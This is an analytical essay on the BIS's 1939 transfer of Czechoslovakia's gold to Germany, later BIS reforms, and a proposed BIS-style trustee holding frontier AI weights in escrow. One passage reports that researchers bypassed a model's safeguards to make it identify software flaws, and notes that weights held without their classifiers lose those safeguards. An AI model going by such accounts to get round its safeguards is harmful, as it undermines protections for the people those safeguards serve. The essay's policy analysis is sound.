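In July 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, called for the abolition of the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". The BIS says the conference thought the bank would have no useful work once the new institutions were running, while Wrenn stresses the accusations of financial wrongdoing. The bank's wartime directors also hurt its reputation. They included Emil Puhl, who, according to the encyclopedia article *Bank for International Settlements*, was responsible for processing dental gold taken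 from concentration camp victims.

The resolution set no date. European central bankers lobbied to keep the BIS, and its board began meeting again in December 1946. In November 1947 Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France and Italy made the BIS the technical agent for a scheme to settle payments among themselves. This gave the BIS a job that the new institutions were not doing, and by early 1948 governments had put the resolution aside.

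Wrenn treats this rescue as part of a longer American, British and German effort to protect Western commercial interests and resist Soviet communism. The bank's new payments work more simply explains why the argument about redundancy became less persuasive, though the two explanations are compatible. The settlement over looted gold came only after the bank's survival was fairly secure. Neither the settlement nor the new work dealt with what had happened to Prague's gold.

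### What Czechoslovakia recovered

Czechoslovakia submitted its claim to the Tripartite Commission in April 1947. The commission gave each country a share of the gold the Allies had found, in proportion to the country's loss. It did not try to return particular bars, since the Germans had melted many of them. This suited Czechoslovakia, because other central banks had acquired most of its London bars.

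The rules also covered gold in accounts abroad that had been "illegally transferred" to Germany. A valid signature on the transfer order, which had satisfied Beyen in 1939, therefore did not by itself defeat Czechoslovakia's claim. But Czechoslovakia had to prove that it had owned the gold and that Germany had forced the transfer.

The commission then asked what Prague had received for the gold. Where the National Bank had sold bars to the Reichsbank under pressure, the commission demanded proof that the proceeds had paid for imports and that those imports had gone to German firms and residents. Hollmann, the Czechoslovak delegate, objected to the commission's statement that the sales had "allowed" the National Bank to finance its obligations. He said that the Germans had controlled both the bank and the import permits, and that many of the goods never entered the country.

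In February 1948 the commission awarded Czechoslovakia a first instalment of 6,074 kg, which it received on 3 May. This was about 13% of the 45,483 kg that Czechoslovakia claimed to have lost, although the commission had said that claimants could expect about half. The commission kept asking questions after this award. In 1950 it asked about the £10 million that Britain had made available after Munich, which the Czechoslovaks said had nothing to do with gold. Michálek believes that the commission was stalling, and that Washington, London and Paris were the real decision-makers.

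By the mid-1950s France was willing to release more gold, but Britain and the United States were not. The United States wanted compensation for American property that Czechoslovakia had nationalised. Czechoslovakia protested that this had no connection with looted gold, but hinted that releasing the gold might help to settle other disputes. In 1955 it told Britain that it would have needed smaller wartime loans if it had not lost its reserves in London. The commission finished examining claims in 1958, but the gold was still not released.

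The Czechoslovak government also considered suing the BIS. In an assessment of February 1955, the finance ministry called the BIS undoubtedly responsible but saw little chance of winning. The time limit for claiming damages had probably passed in 1946, and the limit for a claim on the deposit itself would expire in May. The ministry doubted that a Swiss court would rule against the BIS, since this might undermine confidence in Swiss banking.

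In 1955 the ministry also feared that a court might not accept the state bank as the owner's successor, because the company that had deposited the gold, the National Bank, no longer existed. In 1939 the BIS had obeyed the occupied National Bank because it was legally still the same customer. The ministry recommended writing to remind the BIS of its responsibility, but the planned campaign against the BIS never took place.

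The remaining gold returned to Prague only in 1982. Michálek does not give its weight. If Czechoslovakia ended up with half of its claimed loss, the second instalment would have been roughly 16.7 tonnes:

45,483 kg × 0.5 − 6,074 kg ≈ 16,668 kg

During the war, the Czechoslovak government in exile gave Britain control of the 26.7 tonnes of gold that Britain had blocked in March 1939. Britain later paid about £8 million for it, or roughly £9.30 an ounce, which was more than its 1939 price. Czechoslovakia had spent the money on British goods by 1955.

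## Which later reforms address what went wrong in 1939?

When Prague recovered the last of its gold in 1982, the BIS still had much the same rules as in 1939. Most of its reforms date from the 1990s or later. In the terms of reference for its *Review of the Governance of the Bank for International Settlements* (2004), the bank acknowledged that its basic texts had not changed substantially since 1930. That continuity matters if Wrenn is right that the wartime gold dealings followed from the bank's founding documents and internal structure.

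The table compares the main failures of March 1939 with what has changed since.

| Failure in 1939 | Later change | Would it have helped Prague? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule for orders signed under duress | None in the published texts | No |
| The president could act before the board met | Presidency abolished in 2005; the board can decide remotely | Only if the manager chose to ask the board |
| Directors and managers with ties to the party that gained | Code of conduct; broader board | Slightly |
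| Secrecy | Archives open after 30 years | No, though it helps historians |
| Immunity that kept outsiders from intervening | Confirmed and extended to more countries | No |

Only the opening of the archives was clearly a response to the war years. The BIS had different reasons for the other reforms, such as its growing business outside Europe and newer ideas about how to run a company.

### Orders signed under duress

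The bank's Statutes, in the version in force since January 2019, contain no rule on duress or on what to do when it is unclear who may give orders for an account. The Headquarters Agreement of 1987, which settles the bank's legal status in Switzerland, has no rule on either point. The BIS's *Textes fondamentaux* (2019) collects these documents with the founding treaties.

Article 23 of the Statutes allows the BIS to hold earmarked gold for central banks and transfer it "sur leur ordre" (on their order), but does not require that the order be freely given. Article 56 defines a central bank as one whose job is to regulate a country's currency and credit. The National Bank in Prague still had that job under the occupation, so it would probably have qualified.

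The Statutes have a rule for doubtful ownership, but it concerns the bank's own shares. In January 2001 the BIS forced its private shareholders to sell their shares back for 16,000 Swiss francs a share. If the bank doubted who owned a share, it could set the money aside until the claimants had proved their rights. A similar rule for gold would have let Beyen hold the Czechoslovak gold without first deciding whether Germany had coerced anyone.

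Such a rule would be fairly easy to adopt. The board sets the rules for the accounts that Article 23 describes, and most of its decisions need only a simple majority. If the board put the rule in the Statutes instead, the bank's charter would give the rule precedence over conflicting Swiss law. The board may already have adopted a similar rule in its contracts with depositors, which the published collection does not include.

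A different safeguard, in Article 19, requires the BIS board to give a country's central bank a chance to object before the BIS carries out a financial operation on that country's market or in its currency. An objection stops the operation. If this article already applied in 1939, as the bank's remark about its basic texts suggests, Norman could perhaps have used it against the swaps in London. But it protects the monetary policy of the country where the BIS operates, so an occupied customer benefits only if that country's central bank wants to help, and Norman did not. It is also unclear whether moving earmarked gold between two accounts counts as an operation on a market.

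A central bank that disagrees with the BIS about the Statutes can go to the arbitral tribunal created by the Hague agreement of 1930. Under Article 54, the tribunal's president can order temporary protective measures before any ruling, which is roughly what Paris bankers wanted in 1939. However, the dispute must concern the interpretation or application of the Statutes, which contain no rule on duress. An occupied central bank would also be unlikely to bring a case, since the occupier would control it.

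Depositors can also sue the BIS in the ordinary courts over a banking transaction, unless they have agreed to arbitration. That might help a central bank claim damages once its country was free again, if it acted within the time limit that Czechoslovakia seems to have missed.

### Acting without the board

The BIS abolished Beyen's office, the presidency, in June 2005. According to Central Banking's *BIS amends Statutes to streamline governance*, one person had served as both president and chairman of the board since 1948. The Statutes made the president chief executive, but the president worked only part-time and the general manager actually ran the bank. Klaus Hopt, Reinier Kraakman and Jean-Victor Louis, the outside experts who wrote the 2004 BIS review, had recommended ending this mismatch.

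The general manager now answers to the board, and any commitment by the bank requires two authorised signatures. The board must meet at least six times a year, compared with monthly in the 1930s, but it can also decide by telephone, video or letter unless five directors ask for a meeting. In a case like March 1939, the general manager could get a board decision within hours.

No article obliges the general manager to ask for one. Hopt and colleagues considered how to keep a check on executive decisions once the presidency was abolished. They advised against requiring board approval for more decisions, because this would increase the legal responsibility of part-time directors. They suggested instead that the chief executive be required to tell the chairman about important issues. They also found it "hard to imagine" a chief executive making a major decision without consulting the chairman.

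Beyen went ahead with the 1939 gold transfer before the board met. Experts suggested a duty to inform the chairman, but the Bank's current Statutes do not include one.

The experts also discussed requiring a second manager to approve the most important decisions. This could stop a chief executive from acting alone on a bad judgment. It would not have prevented the 1939 transfer, because the German manager reportedly agreed with Beyen.

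### A broader board

From 1994 the BIS admitted more central banks and gradually widened its board, aiming to include all the emerging economies that mattered to the world's financial system. It had been taking on more banking business for central banks outside Europe, and its leadership no longer reflected its customers. According to the BIS's *Profile* (2000), 49 central banks had voting rights. There were 55 by 2004, and 63 central banks now own the bank.

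The governors of the central banks of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the BIS board by right. When the BIS (2017) announced a change to its Statutes, each governor could also appoint a second director of the same nationality, so the six countries could fill 12 of the 21 seats, or 57%. Since 2019 the six governors have shared a single extra appointment, which gives their countries 7 of 18 seats, or 39%.

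Central Banking's *BIS rewrites statutes to boost board diversity* reports that six governments, including Switzerland's, had to approve this change first. Governments can evidently agree to amend the founding rules when they want to. But the six governors kept some power, because a majority of them, as well as two-thirds of the whole board, must still support any amendment to the Statutes.

All 18 seats are now filled, according to the BIS. The directors include the governors of the central banks of China, India, Brazil, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. Fabio Panetta of Italy has been the chair since June 2026. The United States is the only country with two directors. In 1939 Germany had three of the 17 directors, and Germany, Italy and Japan together had seven.

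An aggressor and its allies would find it harder to dominate the board today. But this matters only if the board gets to vote, and in March 1939 it did not. A small occupied country might still have no say, because most member central banks have no seat on the board, just as Czechoslovakia's had none in 1939.

The end of private shareholding in 2001 had even less to do with the failures of 1939. Private shareholders had no votes, and there is no sign that they influenced the transfer. Removing them may even have made the bank slightly harder to challenge, because Article 54 gives shareholders access to the arbitral tribunal, and only central banks are now shareholders.

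### Conflicts of interest

Article 30 of the Statutes bars members and officials of governments from the board unless they are central bank governors. Walther Funk, who was both a minister and head of the Reichsbank, could therefore have kept his seat under the present wording.

The BIS's *Code of Conduct for Members of the Board of Directors* asks directors to act in the bank's interests, but only so far as this is consistent with their responsibilities to their home central banks. A director who has a conflict of interest with the BIS should take appropriate action and inform the chairman or vice-chairman, who may raise the matter with the board. The code does not require the director to withdraw from the decision.

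If this code had applied to Funk and the order from Prague had come before the board, his duty to the Reichsbank, which stood to gain 23 tonnes of gold, would have ranked above his duty to the BIS. At most, he would have had to tell Sir Otto Niemeyer about the conflict, and he could then have voted. He might have argued that he didn't have to disclose it at all, since the code covers conflicts with the BIS but doesn't mention conflicts with its customers.

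Hopt and colleagues criticised the code in 2004 for not requiring directors to withdraw. They saw little risk that governors would use their seats for personal gain, but warned that a governor's country might have political interests at odds with the bank's objectives. Governors could not easily serve on the board if they had to put the BIS ahead of the central banks they run, because the BIS exists so that those banks can cooperate. Excluding a governor from one vote about one customer's gold would be a much smaller demand.

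The Statutes are somewhat stricter with managers. The general manager and the deputy may not hold another office that the board thinks would interfere with their duties to the bank. Beyen's job at Unilever would not have broken this rule, because he was due to start it only after leaving Basel.

### The archives

In April 1997 the board decided to open the bank's historical archives. The BIS (1997) announced the decision in May, along with the audited note on its wartime gold dealings with the Reichsbank. It promised historians access from July to the main wartime files, and from early 1998 to all papers more than 30 years old.

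That note begins on 1 September 1939, so the audit did not cover the transfer of Prague's gold. The BIS published the details of the March swaps in a separate note. These records and the archives have made it possible to check the bank's account of events.

Depositors need information much sooner than historians do. Under a 30-year rule, papers about a disputed transfer in 2026 would become public around 2056. The Statutes also require the bank to publish a monthly statement of its accounts, but such statements did not show the 1939 transfer.

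Some of this secrecy has a good reason, because a central bank moving its reserves out of an invader's reach, as Prague did in the 1930s, does not want the invader to find out. But the code of conduct lets directors share confidential information about the BIS with colleagues at their home central banks who need to know it. This exception might be more dangerous than publishing an old order if a director from a hostile country learned where a customer kept its gold.

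### Immunity and Argentina's deposits

The treaty immunity that Simon cited in 1939 is still in force, so a British government that did not want to intervene could cite it again. The UK Government's *Host Country Agreement UK Bank for Int Settlements* (2021) refers to the 1936 Protocol. The Headquarters Agreement gives deposits similar protection, and the BIS's *Overview* lists further agreements about the bank's legal status with countries including China, Mexico, France, Germany and Canada.

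The immunity now has an explicit exception. The Statutes and the Headquarters Agreement allow courts and governments to seize or freeze a deposit if the BIS expressly agrees beforehand. The BIS could therefore invite a court to hold gold while the court decided who owned it.

Argentina's creditors tested the protection. In the autumn of 2005, Argentina's central bank began moving more than $2 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to the BIS. Letters Blogatory's *Cases of the Day* explains that the central bank wanted to support the peso and keep the reserves away from the country's creditors. By the time creditors got the New York account frozen, only $105 million was left in it. In 2011 a US appeals court ruled that the law on foreign central banks' property protected even that money.

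Two of the creditors, the investment funds NML Capital and EM Limited, had won judgments against Argentina in New York for $284 million and $724 million. In 2009 they asked to have Argentina's assets at the BIS attached, or frozen to secure the debt (Swiss Federal Office of Justice, 2012). The Swiss Federal Court ruled against them in July 2010.

The funds also wanted the Swiss foreign ministry to persuade the BIS to consent. The Federal Court confirmed that nobody could attach the deposits without the BIS's consent, in a ruling that appears in Omnilex's *Inadmissibility of public law appeal on diplomatic intervention*. The Swiss government rejected the funds' complaint in October 2012. It explained that the Swiss authorities had no role in managing foreign central banks' deposits at the BIS, according to MercoPress' *Hedge funds targeting Argentina miss the target* (2012).

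The Swiss authorities were procedurally neutral, since they applied the immunity without considering whether Argentina ought to pay its debts. The outcome also served the deposit's beneficiary, Argentina's central bank, which kept its reserves. The two kinds of neutrality led to the same result because nobody disputed who could give orders for the account. Immunity works well against outsiders such as these creditors, but in 1939 Germany had the signatures of the National Bank's own officials.

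### Russia, mBridge and sanctions

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BIS announced that it had suspended the Russian central bank from all its services and meetings (Euronews, *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services*, 2022). A spokeswoman said the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would not help anyone get around them (RTÉ, *Bank for International Settlements suspends Russian central bank*). Ukraine's central bank said it had asked for the suspension (National Bank of Ukraine, *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*). The announcement did not make clear whether the board or the managers had made the decision.

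The suspension broke with procedural neutrality, since under Beyen's rule the BIS would have kept carrying out Russia's orders. It is also hard to call the decision neutral toward beneficiaries, because Russia's central bank was the customer and lost its usual services. The BIS instead followed the judgment of the governments that had imposed sanctions. It may have had little practical choice if it wanted to keep doing business in their markets and currencies, but its immunity from government restrictions suggests that it had some legal choice. The Statutes have no article on suspending a member, although the board's general power to decide which operations the bank undertakes may be enough to allow it.

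Sanctions also came up when the BIS left mBridge, a project for making international payments with central banks' digital currencies. The BIS had developed it with the monetary authorities of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia joined later. In October 2024 Agustín Carstens, then general manager of the BIS, announced that the bank was handing the project over to these partners. He said they were ready to run it themselves and denied that the decision was political, but also insisted that the bank's projects must not help anyone evade sanctions. The BIS was not holding the partners' reserves, so its exit from mBridge is weak evidence of how it would treat a depositor.

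The Russian case is more relevant because it shows that the BIS will now refuse to serve an aggressor's central bank. If the BIS had suspended the Reichsbank in March 1939, Prague's gold could not have gone into the Reichsbank's account. But Britain had blocked only Czechoslovak assets, so if the BIS had waited for sanctions on Germany, it would have had none to follow.

The BIS's 2022 response would also have been too slow in 1939. It announced the suspension 14 days after the invasion, whereas the gold left Prague's account six days after the occupation began.

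Russia never captured Ukraine's central bank, so the BIS did not have to decide whether to obey officials working under occupation. An occupier under sanctions could order such officials to send their central bank's gold to a bank in a third country that had imposed no sanctions. Sanctions on the aggressor alone would not require the BIS to refuse the transfer, because the instruction would come from the victim's own central bank.

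## How would holding AI weights differ from holding gold?

Prague moved its gold abroad because it feared an invader would take it. Countries that rely on foreign AI models worry more about losing access to them. In June 2026 every user of two leading models lost access at once.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

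On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from accessing two of its models, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

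Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for some American users, including more than 100 companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and access returned the next day.

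Anthropic had opened its programme for cyber defenders to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, only on 2 June. Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, conclude that a private company grants Europe its strongest cyber capability and a foreign government can revoke it. The London defence institute RUSI similarly concluded in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that even allies can lose a leading model overnight. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the reaction abroad focused more on American power than on what the models could do in the wrong hands.

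### Has anyone proposed an escrow?

No one appears to have published a plan for the BIS or any central bank to hold AI weights for other countries. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) uses the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, as a model for rules on the most dangerous AI systems. He argues that most countries will reject such rules unless they also get access to the technology. But he would provide that access through open models and shared computing centres, so nobody would need to hold weights in escrow.

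The closest real arrangement concerns ordinary software. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If a court required the company to suspend its services in Europe, European partners would have the legal right to use the code. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), a review of Microsoft's European promises, describes a partnership with the German provider Delos Cloud to keep services running in a crisis, but does not mention the Swiss repository.

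Papers written for other purposes, such as testing secret models or locking models to particular chips, describe the technical parts of a weight escrow. The sequence below combines these parts with the usual steps of software escrow. It is a reconstruction, and apparently no one has tried all of it with a leading model.

### From deposit to release

To deposit a model with a trustee, the developer would have to hand over the weights, the software that runs them and the safeguards outside them. Anthropic relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests to Fable. Since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, a trustee with Fable's weights but not its classifiers would hold something close to Mythos. Other safeguards are in the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains the weights could remove these safeguards.

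The deposit would also have to take place before any dispute. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that when the US government lifted its controls, it told Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". Sending weights to a trustee abroad would presumably count as an export, and if the trustee then sent them to another country, that would count as a re-export. A new order could therefore block a deposit, and the US government might claim that the order also covered weights already abroad.

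A trustee can weigh a gold bar and test its purity, but a file of a trillion numbers looks much the same whether the model is excellent or useless. A digital fingerprint of the file would show whether anyone had changed it since the deposit, but not whether the developer had deposited the right model.

The trustee would have to run the deposited model to check that it matches the one the developer offers to the public. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model without seeing its weights or revealing the institute's biology questions to Anthropic. The weights and questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps its contents private, and the test took less than two hours. A trustee could use a similar set-up to put the same questions to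 the deposited model and the developer's public service, then compare the answers.

**Storage.** Anyone can store an encrypted file without being able to read it. *Confidential Model Sharing Protocol for Distributed Transfer Learning and Blockchain-Governed Access* (2026) describes a system that stores the encrypted model on a distributed network and manages the keys separately. A trustee could likewise keep copies in several countries in case one site failed. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

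Each unencrypted copy of the weights gives thieves another target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights at a few sites and warns that protecting them against the most capable states could take many years.

A depositor of gold has nothing more to do once it is in the vault, but an AI developer would have to deposit each new version of the weights, and the trustee would have to test each one.

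**Release condition.** Suppose the agreement let a country have the weights after a government order had cut it off for 30 days. The June interruption was too short to meet that condition. It would have met a one-week condition, but that would force the trustee to decide irreversibly during a dispute that might soon end. The wording matters too. Microsoft's promise about its Swiss repository applies if a court requires a suspension, whereas the June order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary that took effect immediately.

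Somebody must also decide whether the condition has been met. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no single government, company or regulator should be able to revoke a model's licence or slow the model down remotely. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model.

**Release.** The trustee could hand over the file, or keep it and run the model for the beneficiary to use. Countries may well prefer the file. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which discusses a joint project among allies, says members may want the weights themselves and notes that running a model in several countries can make it faster and more efficient.

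A trustee that hands over a model's weights gives up control of them. A company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, update the safeguards and cut off a user, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. A contract would not help much. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open models despite a licence that prohibited it. If the trustee ran the model itself, it would keep these controls, but it would need a data centre and the beneficiary would still depend on someone else's service.

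**Computers.** A trillion parameters at one byte each take a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, so four chips could barely hold one copy of the weights, and eight would leave enough memory to run the model. Serving a government would take many sets of eight. Japan's Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 Rubin chips, enough for some 3,400 sets. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the cluster will remain exposed to US jurisdiction. A government that cut off access to a model could also restrict the supply of chips needed to run it.

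### Splitting the key

If the weights are encrypted, the trustee has to guard only a key of perhaps 32 bytes rather than a terabyte of data. If one institution held the whole key, whoever controlled its officials would control the weights, much as Germany got the gold by controlling the National Bank's officials. The trustee could instead split the key among several holders, so that a set number of them could rebuild it together but a smaller group would learn nothing about it.

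The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Choose a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as:

y = 7 + 3x

Each holder gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One holder alone can't find the 7, because lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible height. A scheme that requires three holders uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use arithmetic based on remainders, which ensures that one share reveals nothing.

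Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the closest published scheme for holding weights. It proposes that nine founding countries jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Each country would receive part of the encrypted weights, "if technically feasible", and two-thirds of the countries, or six, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The aim is to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself, not to guarantee access for outsiders.

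Under this scheme, six other founders could decrypt the weights without American help. But the project's rules also require two-thirds of the votes to release weights, and the United States would have 52%. It could therefore legally veto a release that the others could technically carry out. An escrow for countries worried about an American cut-off would need a different voting rule.

The number of holders who must agree also involves a trade-off. If there are n holders and k of them must agree, somebody who wants to force a wrongful release must control k of them. Somebody who wants to block a rightful release needs only n − k + 1. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With nine holders, the options include:

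| Holders who must agree | Needed to force a wrongful release | Needed to block a rightful release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |

Adding holders makes both kinds of interference harder, but only if the holders are independent. Nine central banks might act as one holder in a crisis if their governments all follow the same ally. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines split keys for identity records in China and warns that the state would probably appoint all the holders, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". It adds that managing keys across many institutions is expensive, and that a legitimate request fails if too few holders are available.

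A split key protects the weights only until the holders rebuild it. After that, anyone with the decrypted file can copy it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a possible remedy called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only authorised chips can decrypt and run them. A beneficiary could then use the model without having a readable copy. But if the oversight body could also withdraw permission, the beneficiary could lose access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that even allies may avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

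*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further and splits the model itself. Each participant runs only one part, and the weights keep changing so that parts collected at different times do not fit together. No participant could hand over the complete model, even under duress. But the model works only while enough participants keep running their parts, so a country that joined to avoid being cut off would depend on the others.

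### Assets held as a hostage

Patell and Guest (2026) discuss escrow in *Demonstrating Restraint*, but as a way for the United States to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Under this proposal, one of their more speculative ones, the US would place money, other assets or computing resources with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. The assets would guarantee good behaviour, with no beneficiary waiting to use them. Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to agree to this today, and some of their objections apply even more strongly to weights.

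One objection is that the assets may matter too little. A sum that is large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. An appendix to the paper models promises that are costly to break. A state tempted to dominate its rivals would gain V by breaking its promise and lose m, so it keeps the promise only if:

m ≥ V

The same comparison applies to a forfeited deposit. Powerful AI could make V enormous, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

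Holding AI weights would give a trustee little leverage over the depositor. The depositor keeps its own copy, so their release would end only its exclusive control of the model, which is worth less as competitors catch up. A government that already had a newer model would have little reason to fear the release of an old one.

Patell and Guest also worry that an aggressive state with powerful AI could take the assets back by force. They reply that the third party could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, so the aggressor would have to strike the rival and the escrow at the same time. This would not work for weights held for a beneficiary. A hostile depositor has its own copy, so destroying the escrowed copy would give the depositor what it wanted. The trustee would instead have to get the weights to the beneficiaries quickly, and somebody might stage an attack to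 trigger that release.

It is also hard to decide when to return the assets, since the US could wait until it had them back and then break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the US could keep AI chips abroad indefinitely and use them remotely. Weights mostly avoid this problem, because the developer can keep using its model while the trustee holds a copy.

### Copies, mistakes and delay

The developers of leading closed models generally keep their sizes secret, but a trillion parameters is a convenient round number. At one byte each, copying them over a fast 10-gigabit connection would take:

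1 trillion bytes × 8 = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

In 1939 the last bars from Brussels reached Germany about two weeks after the transfer in London, and for part of that time somebody could have stopped some of the gold. Nobody would have much chance to stop a copy of the weights. The trustee also might not notice a theft, because the original file would still be there.

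| | Gold | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a transfer | The old holder has less | There is one more copy |
| How to check it | Weigh it and test its purity | Run the model and compare its answers |
| Value over time | Does not depend on the depositor's later work | Falls as newer models appear |
| After a wrongful release | Other gold can replace it | Nobody can recall the copies |
| After a wrongful refusal | The owner still has the same gold | The beneficiary eventually gets an older model |
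| What the owner needs to use it | A buyer | Chips, electricity and engineers |

Czechoslovakia could accept different bars in 1982 because gold is interchangeable. If a trustee wrongly released a developer's weights, giving the developer a replacement copy would be pointless because it would still have its own file. The developer would have lost control over who used the model. A court could award it money for lost sales but could not erase the copies. If criminals used the model for cyberattacks, the victims would probably have no rights under the escrow agreement.

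A wrongful refusal delays the beneficiary, and how much the delay matters depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Commentators often say open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though RUSI cautioned in June that the evidence for this lag can be challenged. It added that the gap had narrowed sharply, although closed models were still better at the hardest tasks in exploiting software flaws. Brookings describes the leading Chinese open-weight models as close to the frontier.

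Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is somewhere between three and six months. A developer could deposit the best model in the world on the day of its release, and within half a year at most anyone could download something equally good. If the value of this lead declines evenly, a ten-day delay by the trustee would use up:

10 ÷ 91 days ≈ 11% of a three-month lead

10 ÷ 183 days ≈ 5% of a six-month lead

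Delaying the transfer by ten days in 1939 would have cost roughly a tenth of one percent of the gold's value, so Beyen could have avoided the mistake at little expense. A trustee of AI weights would not have such an easy way to avoid a mistake, because waiting would use up the beneficiary's lead and releasing the weights could not be undone.

Regular updates would help only while the depositor was willing to provide them. A government that had ordered a developer to cut off foreign users would presumably also forbid it to send those users' trustee a better model. The deposited version would then start to fall behind just when the beneficiary needed it.

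But an old model still works. A tax office that had built its software around one could keep using it for years, and might care more about continuity than about having the latest version. An old model would be less useful for cyber defence, because attackers may have newer ones. An escrow is therefore better suited to keeping existing services running than to keeping a country supplied with the most advanced models.

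A trustee arrangement would also have to compete with simpler options. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback in case access to closed ones is restricted. Wan and colleagues want mid-sized countries to build their own models together, though Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States. An open-weight model is available now and needs no trustee. Once a country has downloaded it, no foreign government can order a developer to take it back.

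## Would a trustee run like a central bank stay neutral toward the beneficiaries of AI weights?

Open-weight models will not satisfy every country, and one that wants guaranteed access to a closed model needs someone to hold the weights. Central banks have long experience of holding valuable property for foreign states. Several governments could set up a trustee for AI weights modelled on the BIS, with central bank governors on its board, professional managers in a neutral country, and a treaty protecting whatever it holds. Nobody appears to have published rules for such a body, so its behaviour has to be inferred from the BIS's history and present Statutes, and from recent work on AI agreements.

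### What a central bank would bring

A trustee would be most useful to countries that do not trust the supplier's government. Stanford FSI reports that other countries often doubt that the United States is a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, American assurances matter less than mutual leverage. But a country could perhaps threaten to withhold minerals or data only once, because AI companies would then look for other sources.

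*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that AI export deals include "enforceable continuity guarantees" and fallback purchase rights. But it is hard to enforce a guarantee against the government that gave it. A trustee that already had the weights would need no further help from that government, at least for that version of the model. Stauffacher notes that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has under-delivered on its promise of peaceful technology in return for restraint. He concludes from this that promises of AI access will be credible only if the access is "real, funded, and early", and depositing weights before a dispute would meet at least the last condition.

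Treaty immunity would help keep the weights with the trustee. It protected Argentina's reserves in Basel from creditors who had won judgments worth about $1 billion. Rival owners would also help, since no single government could easily control a bank whose board includes the central bank governors of the United States, China and India. Applying the same rule to every customer, as bankers habitually do, may be the only kind of neutrality that rivals can agree on in advance. Stauffacher similarly argues that rivals can negotiate safety rules if the rules depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it.

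In Estonia's case, the BIS protected its customer better than the central bank of neutral Sweden did. In 1940 Estonia held 2.6 tonnes of gold in New York through the BIS. Kangro (2023), in *The Price of Continuity*, a University of Tartu thesis based on the archive of Estonia's consulate in New York, recounts that the BIS kept this gold frozen after the war and restored the Bank of Estonia's rights in June 1992. Sweden's central bank held about a quarter of Estonia's foreign gold and gave that gold to the Soviet Union after Sweden recognised the annexation of Estonia.

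### Why the same qualities could fail

Immunity binds only the governments that accept it. The United States did not sign the 1930 convention that created the BIS, and Kangro notes that it froze all the BIS's assets on American soil during the Second World War. The US government is also the one most likely to object to releasing American weights, so an AI trustee would need it to sign a new treaty. Where immunity does hold, it blocks governments trying to protect the assets as well as those trying to seize them. In 1939 the British government cited the BIS's immunity as the reason it could not save Czechoslovakia's gold.

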